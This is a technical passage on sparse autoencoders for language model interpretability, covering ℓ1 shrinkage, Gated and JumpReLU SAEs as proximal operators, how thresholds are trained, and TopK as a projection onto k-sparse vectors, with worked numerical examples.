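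They divided the length of each reconstruction by the length of its input. This ratio averaged between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and 0.995 in the last. Taken at face value, these averages mean that the reconstructions in the first five layers were 11% to 16% too short.

The ratio overstates shrinkage, however, because a reconstruction can also be too short when the SAE misses part of the input. If an input has a component of size 4 along an atom and a component of size 3 that no atom can represent, the best possible reconstruction has length 4 and the input has length 5, so the ratio is 0.8 without any shrinkage.

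The Gated SAE preprint uses a measure that avoids this problem. It asks by what common factor 1/γ one should multiply all reconstructions to minimize the squared error. Setting the derivative to zero gives

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂ · x],

where E is the average over inputs. In the example just given, γ is 1. For a single atom with an ℓ1 penalty it is (a − λ)/a, so values below 1 indicate shrinkage.

The researchers trained ReLU SAEs with a range of ℓ1 weights at several places in three language models. Their results for one of these places, the attention outputs in layer 20 of Gemma-7B, show the dependence on λ clearly:

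| ℓ1 weight λ | Average number of active latents | γ |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.8 | 0.715 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 25.1 | 0.786 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 50.3 | 0.841 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 97.3 | 0.878 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 329.7 | 0.895 |

The weights look small because the loss for these models divided the squared error by both n and the average activation length. With n = 4,000, a weight of 9 × 10⁻⁵ gives a shift of 18% of that average length.

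Shrinkage grows less than proportionally with λ. From the bottom row to the top, λ rises ninefold, while the shortfall 1 − γ rises less than threefold, from 0.105 to 0.285. A plausible reason is that a larger λ turns off the weak latents, and the strong ones that remain lose a smaller share of their value. Each row is also a separately trained SAE, so the dictionaries differ.

Shrinkage was milder elsewhere. In Pythia-2.8B, γ ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 for attention outputs, excluding one SAE with almost no active latents. It ranged from 0.88 to 0.99 for the outputs of the MLP (feed-forward) layers, and from 0.92 to 1.02 for the residual stream, the running sum passed from layer to layer.

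In the residual stream of Gemma-7B, many ReLU SAEs have γ above 1, meaning that their reconstructions are too long. One SAE in layer 6 has a γ of 1.6, and one in layer 20 has a γ of 2.2. An ℓ1 penalty can't cause this by shrinking codes. In both of these SAEs, fewer than a tenth of the latents were ever active, so failed training seems the likelier cause. The claim that ReLU SAEs shrink their reconstructions is therefore only partly supported at this site, though it is well supported at the others.

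A value of γ close to 1 does not prove that the codes are right either, because γ is computed from the whole reconstruction, including the decoder bias b, which the penalty does not affect. Suppose b has length 10 and a single atom orthogonal to it has strength 1. With λ = 0.5, the latent shrinks from 1 to 0.5, but γ is still 0.998.

### Two remedies from 2024

Wright and Sharkey's remedy was to fine-tune a trained SAE without the ℓ1 penalty. They gave each latent an adjustable scale factor, froze the encoder so that the same latents stayed active, and trained some of the remaining parameters. Training only the scale factors reduced the squared error by 6%, averaged over the layers. It also recovered 16% of the lost perplexity, the extra prediction error when reconstructions replace the model's own activations. Training the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%. Every variant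 that also trained the encoder led to far more active latents, because the loss no longer penalized them.

A scale factor can correct a constant shift at only one strength. With λ = 0.5, strengths of 2 and 4 give codes of 1.5 and 3.5. Multiplying both codes by 4/3 restores the first to 2 but raises the second to 4.67 instead of 4.

Wright and Sharkey used the fine-tuned SAEs to check the theory. If every latent loses the same amount, weak latents should need larger scale factors, and how often a latent is active should not matter. In layer 5, the scale factor did fall with strength, with a correlation of −0.71 between the factor and the logarithm of strength. The amount added had almost no correlation with the logarithm of strength (−0.08), as a constant shift predicts. Contrary to the prediction, frequency also mattered, and its logarithm had a correlation of 0.79 with the factor and 0.57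 with the amount added. After controlling for frequency, the amount added rose somewhat with strength, with a partial correlation of 0.38. The constant shift therefore describes the main trend, but not every effect of the penalty and the training process on these SAEs.

The Gated SAE, introduced two months later, prevents shrinkage during training. For each latent, its encoder computes a gate, which determines whether the latent is active, and a magnitude, which sets its value if it is. The ℓ1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the gate's pre-activation, so lowering the magnitude does not reduce the penalty. An additional loss term keeps the gate informative by training the gate's pre-activations to reconstruct the input through a copy of the decoder. This copy is frozen so that the penalized values do not influence the atoms. The gate and magnitude share their encoder directions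 and differ only in scale and bias, so the trained encoder is a form of JumpReLU.

In Pythia-2.8B, γ was as low as 0.75 for ReLU SAEs in ordinary settings, but between 0.985 and 1.012 for all the Gated SAEs in the preprint's tables. Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for a comparable reconstruction, even though the ReLU SAEs had dictionaries 50% larger to equalize training compute. Human raters found the latents of Gated and ReLU SAEs about equally interpretable. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gated SAEs scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

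Shrinkage explains only a small part of the improvement in reconstruction. To isolate its effect, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of a ReLU SAE trained on a one-layer language model and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent's magnitude. This brought γ to about 1 and improved reconstruction a little, but most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained. They concluded that Gated SAEs also learn better directions. In an ablation that supports this, they let the additional loss term update the decoder, so that penalized values influenced the atoms, and performance fell. The ℓ1 penalty thus affects which atoms an SAE learns, and correcting the codes afterwards doesn't change those atoms.

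### Is a ReLU SAE the case λ → 0?

The measurements above show that the ℓ1 term in the training loss has a considerable effect, although Zhu and colleagues attribute the weaker results of ReLU SAEs to a vanishing ℓ1 penalty. With no penalty anywhere, we would not expect γ to fall as λ rises, or an SAE with 196,608 latents to use only 11 of them on an average input.

Training can also move the penalty from the loss into the encoder. Suppose the inputs are a·d + b with varying strengths a, and the encoder is a plain ReLU with an adjustable bias. For each input, the loss ½(a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = max(a − λ, 0). An encoder with w = d and β = −λ produces this code for every a, so no other encoder achieves a lower loss with this atom. This encoder is a shifted ReLU whose shift equals the penalty weight λ. If the strength is always the same value g > λ, an encoder with β = 0 and w = (1 −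 λ/g)d gives the same code, so a bias near zero does not show that the penalty had no effect.

More generally, if the encoder has a learned bias, the value of λ inside the activation does not change the family of encoders, because a shifted ReLU with bias b_e computes the same function as a plain ReLU with bias b_e − λ. Taking λ → 0 assigns the whole shift to the bias.

Too little sparsity also fails to explain why ReLU SAEs reconstructed worse than Gated SAEs when Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared them at equal numbers of active latents. If a vanishing λ were the problem, raising λ should help, but a larger ℓ1 weight makes the shrinkage worse. A better explanation is that ℓ1 penalizes a coefficient's size as well as its presence. Zhu and colleagues' own experiments cannot decide between these explanations, because they include no ReLU SAE, only JumpReLU, TopK and AbsTopK SAEs.

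The claim does hold under a narrower reading that treats the λ in the activation and the λ in the loss as separate. One can then set the activation's λ to zero, keep the loss's λ positive, and count the entire encoder bias as a learned replacement for −Dᵀb. Under this convention, a ReLU SAE's activation enforces only nonnegativity, while JumpReLU and TopK also remove some positive values. This difference between the activation functions is real, but it does not explain the difference in performance, because the loss and the bias supply the sparsity that the activation leaves out, and in doing so they lower every active value.

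## JumpReLU: the nonnegative ℓ0 penalty

The ℓ0 penalty adds λ for every active latent, whatever its value, so shrinking a value without zeroing it doesn't reduce the penalty. For one coordinate, the problem is to minimize ½(z − u)², plus λ if z is positive, over z ≥ 0. If u > 0, the best positive value is z = u, which has no squared error and an objective value of λ. Setting z = 0 instead removes the penalty but gives a squared term of ½u². Keeping u is therefore better when ½u² > λ, which means u > √(2λ). If u is zero or negative, the solution is z = 0, as for plain ReLU.

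The result is JumpReLU with threshold θ = √(2λ), which Zhu and colleagues prove by the same comparison. At u = θ, both 0 and θ are optimal. Zhu and colleagues keep the latent active there, while the code in *Jumping Ahead* turns it off. The choice hardly matters in practice, since a pre-activation almost never equals its threshold exactly.

With λ = 0.5, the threshold is 1, and the example vector (3, 1.2, 0.4, −0.8) becomes (3, 1.2, 0, 0). The objective is 1.4, of which 1 comes from the two active latents and 0.4 from the two entries set to zero. Also keeping the third latent would raise the objective to 1.82, and dropping the second would raise it to 1.62. For the same λ, shifted ReLU returned (2.5, 0.7, 0, 0), which has the same two active latents. Its objective under the ℓ0 penalty is 1.65, because reducing both values by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared term without lowering the penalty.

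The two activation functions can give different supports for the same λ. With λ = 0.5, a pre-activation of 0.8 gives 0.3 under the ℓ1 penalty and 0 under the ℓ0 penalty. If all pre-activations double, keeping the same latents active requires doubling the ℓ1 weight but quadrupling the ℓ0 weight, because the ℓ0 threshold is proportional to the square root of the weight.

### The threshold under other conventions

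The formula √(2λ) depends on the factor ½ in front of the squared error. Without that factor, keeping u still adds λ to the objective, but setting it to zero adds u², so the threshold is √λ. This version applies to *Jumping Ahead*. With λ = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.71 instead of 1. If the code also divides the squared error by the number of dimensions n, the threshold becomes √(nλ).

Under the ℓ0 penalty, atom length doesn't affect how large a component must be for its atom to be worth using, whereas under an ℓ1 penalty a longer atom has a smaller effective penalty. Suppose an input has a component of size a along a single atom of length s. The objective is ½(a − sz)² plus λ if z > 0. The best positive coefficient is z = a/s, which removes the error, so the atom is worth using when a > √(2λ).

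The threshold on the code does depend on s. An encoder that computes the coefficient a/s needs the threshold √(2λ)/s, which is the smallest coefficient worth keeping. An encoder that uses the raw overlap dᵀ(x − b) = sa would need the threshold s√(2λ), and its active values would still be too large by a factor of s². For s = 2 and λ = 0.5, a component has to exceed 1, so the threshold is 0.5 on the coefficient and 2 on the overlap.

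Rajamanoharan and colleagues fixed the length of each atom at 1 when they trained JumpReLU SAEs. They later found that removing this constraint did not change the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, as expected for a penalty that does not depend on scale. They had not fully explored the consequences of removing it.

### A proximal operator but not a projection

Hindupur and colleagues write JumpReLU as

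ReLU(v − θ) + θH(v − θ),

where v is the pre-activation and H is the unit step function, equal to 1 for positive arguments and 0 for negative ones. Below the threshold both terms are zero. Above it they add up to (v − θ) + θ = v. In the example, with θ = 1, the ReLU term is (2, 0.2, 0, 0) and the step term is (1, 1, 0, 0), which together give (3, 1.2, 0, 0). The ReLU term by itself is the solution for an ℓ1 penalty of weight θ, and the step term restores the amount that this penalty removes.

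Both terms involve projections, since ReLU is a projection and H(t) is the point of {0, 1} nearest to t + ½. But their weighted sum, JumpReLU, is not a projection onto any set. A projection onto a set A leaves every point of A unchanged and returns only points of A, so A would have to be the range of JumpReLU, which is 0 and all values from θ upwards. The point of this set nearest to u is 0 only when u is below θ/2, but JumpReLU returns 0 for every u below θ. With θ = 1, the projection would raise a pre-activation of 0.8 to 1, whereas JumpReLU sets it to 0.

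Adding a penalty of λ for positive values corrects the discrepancy. At u = 0.8, the objective is now 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52 for moving to 1, which is larger than the 0.32 for moving to 0. The definition of a proximal operator, unlike that of a projection, allows such a finite penalty.

### Several penalties with one operator

This calculation has produced a second penalty with the same solution. It forbids values between 0 and θ altogether and adds λ for values of at least θ. A third one is continuous. It rises smoothly from 0 to λ along

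λ − ½(θ − z)², with θ = √(2λ),

and stays at λ from θ onwards. To check that it gives JumpReLU too, add the squared term. For z between 0 and θ, the quadratic terms in z cancel, and the objective is

½u² + (θ − u)z.

If u < θ, this line rises with z, and the objective keeps rising beyond θ, so the minimum is at z = 0. If u > θ, the line falls until z = θ, and beyond θ the objective is ½(z − u)² + λ, which is smallest at z = u.

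| Penalty, together with z ≥ 0 | Value for 0 < z < θ | Value for z ≥ θ | Solutions when u = θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | λ | λ | 0 and θ |
| Forbidden gap | +∞ | λ | 0 and θ |
| Continuous | λ − ½(θ − z)² | λ | every value from 0 to θ |

For λ = 0.5 and z = 0.4, the three penalties are 0.5, infinity and 0.32. Their proximal operators still give the same output for every u except u = θ, where more than one output is optimal.

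Gribonval and Nikolova show that if an operator is defined on the whole real line, any two penalties that produce it differ only by a constant at the values the operator can output. For JumpReLU, a penalty with value 0 at z = 0 must therefore equal θ²/2 at every z ≥ θ. Their general construction sets the penalty to +∞ at values the operator never outputs, which in this case gives the forbidden gap.

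Inside the gap, JumpReLU determines only a lower bound on the penalty φ. At u = θ the best objective value is λ, so any z in the gap must satisfy ½(z − θ)² + φ(z) ≥ λ, or equivalently φ(z) ≥ λ − ½(θ − z)². The continuous penalty equals this bound, so it is the lowest one possible, and the calculation above shows that any higher penalty in the gap also works. At negative z the penalty must be infinite, which is the nonnegativity constraint. JumpReLU returns 0 however negative u is, and if the penalty at some negative z were finite, that z would have a lower objective value than 0 for sufficiently negative u.

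A similar pair of penalties without the sign constraint appears in signal processing. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient and Robust Recovery of Sparse Signal and Image*, list a continuous penalty for hard thresholding and note that the ℓ0 penalty gives the same rule. Their formula, 2 − (√2 − |z|)² for |z| below √2, is too large by a factor of 2. With a squared term of ½(z − u)², it would put the threshold at 2 instead of the intended √2. Halving the formula gives the continuous penalty above with λ = 1.

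### When the alternatives share their minimizers

The proximal problem can be solved separately for each coordinate. In the sparse coding problem the atoms overlap, so penalties with the same proximal operator could lead to different codes. Whether they do depends on the atoms' lengths.

With all coefficients except z_i fixed, the reconstruction error is a quadratic function of z_i with curvature ‖d_i‖². The continuous penalty has curvature −1 between 0 and θ, so the objective has curvature ‖d_i‖² − 1 there. If the atom d_i has length at most 1, the objective is concave on this interval, and any z_i between 0 and θ can move to one of the endpoints without increasing it. Moving all such coefficients one at a time gives a code with no values strictly between 0 and θ, for which the continuous and ℓ0 penalties are equal.

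The two problems therefore have the same minimum value, and every global minimizer of the ℓ0 problem also minimizes the continuous one. If all atoms are shorter than 1, the two problems have the same global minimizers. If some atoms have length exactly 1, the continuous problem can have additional minimizers in the gap, but only where the objective is flat, so rounding them to an end of the gap gives a solution of the ℓ0 problem.

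The forbidden gap also does not exclude any global minimizer of the ℓ0 problem when the atoms have length at most 1. Removing an active latent i from a global minimizer would increase the error by ½‖d_i‖²z_i² and reduce the penalty by λ, so every active coefficient is at least √(2λ)/‖d_i‖, which is at least θ.

The penalties are no longer equivalent when atoms are longer than 1. For one atom of length 2, a component of size a = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, the best code under the ℓ0 penalty is empty, with an objective of 0.32, while the continuous penalty gives z = 0.2 and an objective of 0.26. A weight greater than 1 on the squared term has the same effect, so the continuous penalty no longer gives JumpReLU in a proximal gradient step shorter than 1. The penalty with a forbidden gap fails for the same atom and λ when a = 1.2, because the ℓ0 solution z = 0.6 lies in the forbidden range and the best permitted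 code is empty.

In 2015 Soubies, Blanc-Féraud and Aubert removed the dependence on length with the continuous exact ℓ0 penalty (CEL0). It uses a separate curve for each atom,

λ − ½‖d_i‖²(√(2λ)/‖d_i‖ − z_i)² for z_i below √(2λ)/‖d_i‖, and λ above.

The curvatures now cancel for every atom, so for any dictionary without zero atoms, the problem has the same global minimum as the ℓ0 problem. The original proof covers codes of either sign, and its argument about the ends of the gap also applies to nonnegative codes.

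CEL0 has fewer misleading local minima than the ℓ0 penalty. Under the ℓ0 penalty, the empty code is a local minimum for every input, because any positive coefficient, however small, adds a full λ to the objective. Under CEL0 with unit atoms, the empty code stops being a local minimum once any atom's overlap with x − b exceeds √(2λ), so an algorithm that makes small moves can move away from it.

For an SAE whose atoms have length at most 1, the three penalties define the same factorization problem, since for every dictionary the minimum objective value over codes is the same under all three. Without a limit on length, the version of the continuous penalty with a fixed curve can be made arbitrarily small, as ℓ1 can, by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the atoms to compensate.

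### Training through the jump

JumpReLU is older than its use in SAEs. Erichson and colleagues gave it its name in 2019, in work on defending neural networks against adversarial attacks, and Konda and colleagues had used the same function in autoencoders in 2015. The obstacle for SAEs was learning the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solved this for a loss that contains the ℓ0 penalty itself,

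‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀,

with a separate threshold θ_i for each latent. The number of active latents is the sum of H(u_i − θ_i) over all latents.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot learn θ_i from this loss. For a given input, a small change in θ_i has no effect on the code unless the threshold crosses u_i, which switches the latent on or off abruptly. The derivative of the loss with respect to θ_i is therefore zero except at the jump, where it doesn't exist.

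The average loss over all inputs does not have this problem. When θ_i rises slightly, the inputs whose pre-activation was just above it lose latent i. Each of them saves λ, and its squared error changes by some amount. How many inputs this affects depends on p_i(θ_i), the probability density of u_i at the threshold. The derivative of the expected loss is

(E[2θ_i d_iᵀ(x − x̂) | u_i = θ_i] − λ) · p_i(θ_i).

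The expectation is over inputs exactly at the threshold, where x̂ includes latent i at half its value. With this convention, 2θ_i d_iᵀ(x − x̂) is exactly the increase in squared error from switching the latent off. If the average increase is smaller than λ, the derivative is negative and gradient descent raises the threshold.

Since a batch contains practically no inputs exactly at the threshold, the researchers use inputs near it. They average over a batch of N inputs, but count only those with u_i within ε/2 of θ_i:

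(1/(Nε)) Σ (2θ_i d_iᵀ(x − x̂) − λ).

This is a standard kernel density estimate with bandwidth ε. A narrow window gives a noisy estimate because it contains few inputs, while a wide one can bias the estimate by including inputs too far from the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues scaled the activation vectors to a mean squared length of 1 and found that ε = 0.001 worked well across models and layers. If a latent's density at the threshold were 5, about 20 of the 4,096 inputs in one of their batches would fall inside a window of that width. Smoother kernels, which give more weight to inputs close to the threshold, performed about the same.

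To compute this estimate with standard software, they replace two derivatives. The forward pass uses the true jump. In the backward pass, inside the window, the software takes the derivative with respect to θ_i to be −1/ε for H(u_i − θ_i) and −θ_i/ε for JumpReLU. Outside the window, it takes both to be zero. The chain rule then gives exactly the average above. A method that uses the true function forwards and a substitute derivative backwards is called a straight-through estimator. The term dates from 2013, but the idea is much older, and even the perceptron's learning rule from 1958 can be read this way.

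The implementation trains the logarithm of θ_i, so θ_i stays positive. It also applies ReLU to the pre-activations before JumpReLU. This doesn't change the code z, but it prevents negative pre-activations from entering the window when a threshold is smaller than ε/2. All thresholds start at 0.001, so training begins with an activation function close to plain ReLU.

The ℓ0 term gives a gradient only to the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder weights learn only to reduce the reconstruction error, as they do in a TopK SAE. But the expected number of active latents also depends on the encoder, since raising a latent's bias activates it on the same inputs as lowering its threshold by the same amount. The training method therefore estimates the gradient of the expected loss correctly for the thresholds, apart from the estimation bias from the window, but leaves out part of the gradient for the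 encoder's weights and biases.

### One penalty weight and many thresholds

If the proximal formula held for each latent separately, a threshold θ_i would imply a penalty weight of

λ_i = θ_i²/2

in the convention with the factor ½. The activation function then solves the proximal problem for a weighted ℓ0 penalty, which adds λ_i whenever latent i is active. The loss, however, has the same weight λ for every latent. Unless all thresholds equal √(2λ), the activation and the loss disagree about the cost of a latent.

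The derivative of the expected loss explains how this can happen. For a unit atom, let r_i be what remains of x − b after subtracting the contributions of the other latents. The overlap d_iᵀr_i is the coefficient that latent i should have, given the others. Suppose that, averaged over inputs at the threshold, it equals c_i times the pre-activation θ_i. Setting the derivative to zero, again with the factor ½ in the loss, gives

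θ_i²(c_i − ½) = λ, and therefore λ_i = λ/(2c_i − 1).

If the pre-activation is right on average at the threshold, then c_i = 1 and the threshold is √(2λ), as in the proximal problem. This holds for every latent if the atoms are orthonormal and the encoder keeps W = D and b_e = −Dᵀb, because the other latents then don't affect the overlap.

If the pre-activation is a third too high, c_i is 0.75 and λ_i is twice λ. With λ = 0.5, the threshold settles at 1.41 instead of 1. A latent whose pre-activation is too low has a lower threshold. At c_i = 1.5, λ_i is half of λ and the threshold is 0.71. If c_i is ½ or less, no threshold can balance the two terms at that point, and training raises θ_i further.

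Overlapping atoms easily produce pre-activations that are too high. Suppose two unit atoms d_1 and d_2 have an inner product of 0.5 and the input is 2d_1. An encoder with W = D gives the second latent a pre-activation of 1, but its coefficient should be 0 because the first atom alone accounts for the input. A higher threshold for the second latent can prevent this false activation, but it also removes some weak activations that are real.

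The loss penalizes every active latent by the same λ, so a high threshold does not mean that training penalized that latent more heavily. The threshold also compensates for errors in the pre-activation, which the proximal problem cannot represent because it treats u as the correct target. The encoder's step size affects the threshold's scale, and a rarely active latent may have too few inputs near its threshold to learn it precisely. The λ_i computed from a trained threshold correctly describes the problem that the activation function solves, but not the trade-off in the loss.

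The three penalties have the same proximal operator, but replacing one with another can change the training loss if a latent's threshold is below √(2λ). The latent's code can then contain values between 0 and √(2λ), where the ℓ0 penalty is λ, the continuous penalty is lower, and the penalty with a forbidden gap is infinite.

### Gated SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs

A short calculation confirms that the encoder of a Gated SAE is a form of JumpReLU, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues recall. For one latent, let v = wᵀx, where w is the encoder direction that the gate and the magnitude share. The gate is open when v + b_gate > 0, and the magnitude is ReLU(ρv + b_mag), where the scale ρ is positive. Take u = ρv + b_mag as the pre-activation. The gate is then open exactly when

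u > b_mag − ρb_gate.

If the right-hand side is positive, it is the JumpReLU threshold. If it is zero or negative, the ReLU in the magnitude already removes everything the gate would remove, so the latent is a plain ReLU.

For example, ρ = 2, b_gate = −1 and b_mag = −0.5 give a threshold of 1.5 on the magnitude. At v = 1.2 the gate is open and the latent is 1.9. At v = 0.9 the magnitude would be 1.3, but the gate is closed, so the latent is 0.

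Read as a proximal operator, the Gated SAE's activation function therefore corresponds to a weighted ℓ0 penalty, but its training loss contains an ℓ1 penalty instead. One cannot infer the penalty in an SAE's loss from its activation function, and SAEs with the same activation function can learn different dictionaries. In tests by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, SAEs trained with the ℓ0 loss reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs at equal sparsity.

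### JumpReLU in 2025 and 2026

JumpReLU has remained in regular use. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on four language models to compare them with AbsTopK, again with a bandwidth of 0.001. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose JumpReLU as the main method for a collection of SAEs trained on the Qwen3 language models. The collection covers the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at every layer of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, as well as some layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They cite JumpReLU's slight advantage in earlier comparisons and its record in Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs released in 2024.

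He and colleagues write their loss with the plain ℓ0 penalty, but they report a fixed weight of λ = 1 together with a target for the number of active latents, set to 80 or 160 for the smallest model. This suggests that they used a variant from *Jumping Ahead*, which replaces λ‖z‖₀ with

λ(‖z‖₀/L − 1)²,

where L is the target. In their own test of this variant, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also set λ to 1, and the trained SAEs ended up close to their targets with a similar trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

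With this loss, activating another latent no longer changes the penalty by a constant amount. Going from k to k + 1 active latents changes it by λ(2(k − L) + 1)/L². For λ = 1 and L = 80, another active latent increases the penalty by about 0.0064 on an input that already has 100, but reduces it by about 0.0061 on an input that has 60. No single ℓ0 weight gives both changes. The activation function is still the proximal operator of a weighted ℓ0 penalty, with weights θ_i²/2 that are the same for all inputs.

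Averaged over inputs, the squared penalty is λ times the squared relative error of the mean count plus λ/L² times the variance of the count. It therefore discourages variation in the count between inputs as well as a mean count that is off target. The thresholds can reduce this variation only indirectly, since each latent switches on or off regardless of how many others are active.

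## TopK: projection onto nonnegative k-sparse vectors

TopK doesn't charge for active latents but limits their number. Its output is the vector closest to u among all nonnegative vectors with at most k nonzero entries. The limit ties the coordinates together, but the problem splits again once the support is fixed. If only the latents in a set S may be active, each of them has the plain ReLU problem, with solution max(u_i, 0), and all the others are zero. Letting latent i be active lowers the objective by ½max(u_i, 0)² compared with leaving it at zero. The best objective value for the support S is therefore

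½‖u‖² − ½ Σ_{i∈S} max(u_i, 0)².

The best S has the largest sum. Squaring preserves the order of nonnegative numbers, so S consists of the k largest entries of u, and any negative entries among them become zero.

For the example vector (3, 1.2, 0.4, −0.8), allowing each entry to be nonzero reduces the objective by up to 4.5, 0.72, 0.08 and 0 respectively. With k = 2 the solution is (3, 1.2, 0, 0), and the objective falls from 5.62 to 0.40. With k = 4 the solution is (3, 1.2, 0.4, 0), the same as for k = 3 and for plain ReLU, because the fourth entry is negative and is set to zero. The active latents keep their full values, as under JumpReLU.

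ReLU can be applied before or after selecting the k largest entries by signed value. If entries are ranked by magnitude, ReLU must come first. Bolte, Sabach and Teboulle (2014) proved that setting negative entries to zero and then keeping the k largest magnitudes gives the projection. The reverse order can fail. With k = 3, the nearest 3-sparse vector with negative entries allowed is (3, 1.2, 0, −0.8), which is also the output of AbsTopK. Applying ReLU to it gives (3, 1.2, 0, 0), with an objective of 0.40, although keeping the third entry instead of −0.8 would give 0.32.

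Hindupur and colleagues list the correct set for TopK in their table of projections, but their theorem calls TopK a projection onto the union of all k-sparse subspaces. These subspaces also contain negative codes, so the theorem describes only what happens after ReLU.

### Ties and missing positive entries

If the kth and (k + 1)th largest entries of u are equal and positive, u has more than one nearest point. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping the tied entry with the smallest index. Ties occur only on a set of inputs with zero volume, unless two latents have the same encoder weights and bias.

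The case of fewer than k positive entries matters more for the theory, because definitions of TopK differ there. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) defines TopK without an inner ReLU, so it keeps the k largest entries whatever their sign. For the example vector and k = 4, this version returns u itself, which is outside the allowed set because it contains −0.8.

For k < m, the version without ReLU isn't the proximal operator of any other penalty either. Suppose a penalty r gives the outputs p at u and p′ at u′. At u, the objective value of p is no higher than that of p′, and at u′ the reverse holds. Adding these two inequalities cancels r and leaves

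(p − p′)ᵀ(u − u′) ≥ 0.

Take k = 1, u = (−1, −2) and u′ = (−2, −1). Without ReLU, the outputs are (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the product is −2. With ReLU, both outputs are zero and the inequality holds. The same example works for larger k after adding k − 1 positive entries that are equal in u and u′.

In practice, the inner ReLU seems to make little difference. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used one in their code for *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* and found that the training curves with and without it were indistinguishable. They explain that for reasonable choices of k, the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive. A small k doesn't guarantee this, since strongly negative encoder biases could leave fewer than k positive pre-activations even in a very wide SAE.

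### A threshold for each input

For a single input without a tie, TopK is a JumpReLU whose threshold lies between the kth and (k + 1)th largest entries. In the example with k = 2, any threshold between 0.4 and 1.2 keeps the same two latents. Since θ = √(2λ), these thresholds correspond to ℓ0 weights between 0.08 and 0.72. Before the penalty, keeping the third-largest latent reduces the objective by 0.08, and keeping the second-largest reduces it by 0.72. An ℓ0 penalty keeps a latent if this reduction exceeds λ, so λ must lie between these two values to keep only the two largest latents.

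| k | TopK output | Objective value | ℓ0 weights with the same output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 1.12 | 0.72 to 4.5 |
| 2 | (3, 1.2, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.08 to 0.72 |
| 3 or 4 | (3, 1.2, 0.4, 0) | 0.32 | 0 to 0.08 |

When the weight is at an endpoint of its interval, the ℓ0 problem has two solutions, one of which is the TopK output. If the kth and (k + 1)th entries are tied, the interval shrinks to a single weight. At that weight, the TopK output is still a solution of the ℓ0 problem, but a JumpReLU with a single threshold keeps either both tied entries or neither.

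The equivalence holds only one input at a time, because TopK fixes the number of active latents and the ℓ0 weight that gives this number varies between inputs. For example, with k = 2, TopK keeps 0.8 in the pre-activations (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6) but discards 3 in (5, 4, 3, 2). To reproduce this, the ℓ0 weight would have to be between 0.245 and 0.32 for the first vector and between 4.5 and 8 for the second. JumpReLU uses the same weight for every input, so the number of active latents varies. With θ = 1, it activates none for the first vector and all four for the second. BatchTopK lies between the two, since it fixes the total number of active latents across a batch but lets the number vary between inputs.

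In the sparse coding problem, where atoms overlap, a suitable weight λ may not exist even for a single input. *Bayesian l0 Regularized Least Squares* (Polson and Sun, 2017) compares the penalized and constrained problems for linear regression. For every λ there is a k for which the two have the same solution, but for a given k there may be no such λ.

Let f_j be the smallest reconstruction error with at most j active latents. The best code with k active latents also solves the penalized problem if

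(f_k − f_i)/(i − k) ≤ λ for all i > k, and λ ≤ (f_j − f_k)/(k − j) for all j < k.

Polson and Sun's printed formula omits the divisions by i − k and k − j, so both of its limits can be too high. For the example vector and k = 1, it gives a lower limit of 0.80 instead of 0.72. They also give the threshold of the ℓ0 operator as λ, but with the factor ½ in their objective, it should be √(2λ).

The conditions can always be met for the activation function, because each further latent lowers the objective by no more than the previous one. When atoms overlap, a later latent can lower it by more. Take the unit atoms (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and the input x − b = (1.2, 0), which is their sum. The smallest errors with zero, one and two active latents are 0.72, 0.46 and 0. The first latent lowers the error by 0.26 and the second by 0.46, because the atoms' vertical parts cancel only when both are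 active. For k = 1, λ would have to be at least 0.46 and at most 0.26. The ℓ0 solution uses both atoms if λ is below 0.36 and neither if λ is above it, so no λ gives the code obtained by allowing only one active latent.

### Scaling the pre-activations

If z is a nonnegative vector with at most k nonzero entries, then so is cz for every c > 0. Scaling u by c therefore scales its nearest point by c as well:

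TopK(cu) = c · TopK(u).

Scaling the input by a constant c > 0 does not change which latents TopK keeps. The same is true of plain ReLU, but not of JumpReLU with a fixed threshold. Halving the example vector gives (1.5, 0.6, 0.2, −0.4). With k = 2, TopK returns (1.5, 0.6, 0, 0), but a JumpReLU with θ = 1 keeps only the first latent. Tripling the example vector makes the JumpReLU keep three. To keep the same latents as TopK, its threshold would have to scale with c and its penalty weight with c². For the halved vector, the penalty weights that keep the same latents as k = 2 range from 0.02 to 0.18.

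TopK simplifies the one-step encoder. With an ℓ1 or ℓ0 penalty, a step of length μ needs the penalty weight μλ, but a limit of k nonzero entries has no weight to adjust. The first step therefore selects the same support for every μ, and only the magnitude of the code depends on μ.

The scaling has to be the same for all latents. Multiplying only the third latent's encoder weights by 4 would raise its pre-activation in the example from 0.4 to 1.6, and the third latent would displace the second from the top k.

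For the encoder as a whole, the property holds if the pre-activations are proportional to x − b. This is the case in the SAEs of Gao and colleagues, which compute

z = TopK(Wᵀ(x − b))

and have no separate encoder bias. With a separate bias, the support can depend on the size of x − b. Suppose two latents have overlaps of 2 and 1.8 with the centred input, and the second has a bias of 0.3. With k = 1, the second latent wins by 2.1 to 2. If x − b doubles, the first wins by 4 to 3.9.

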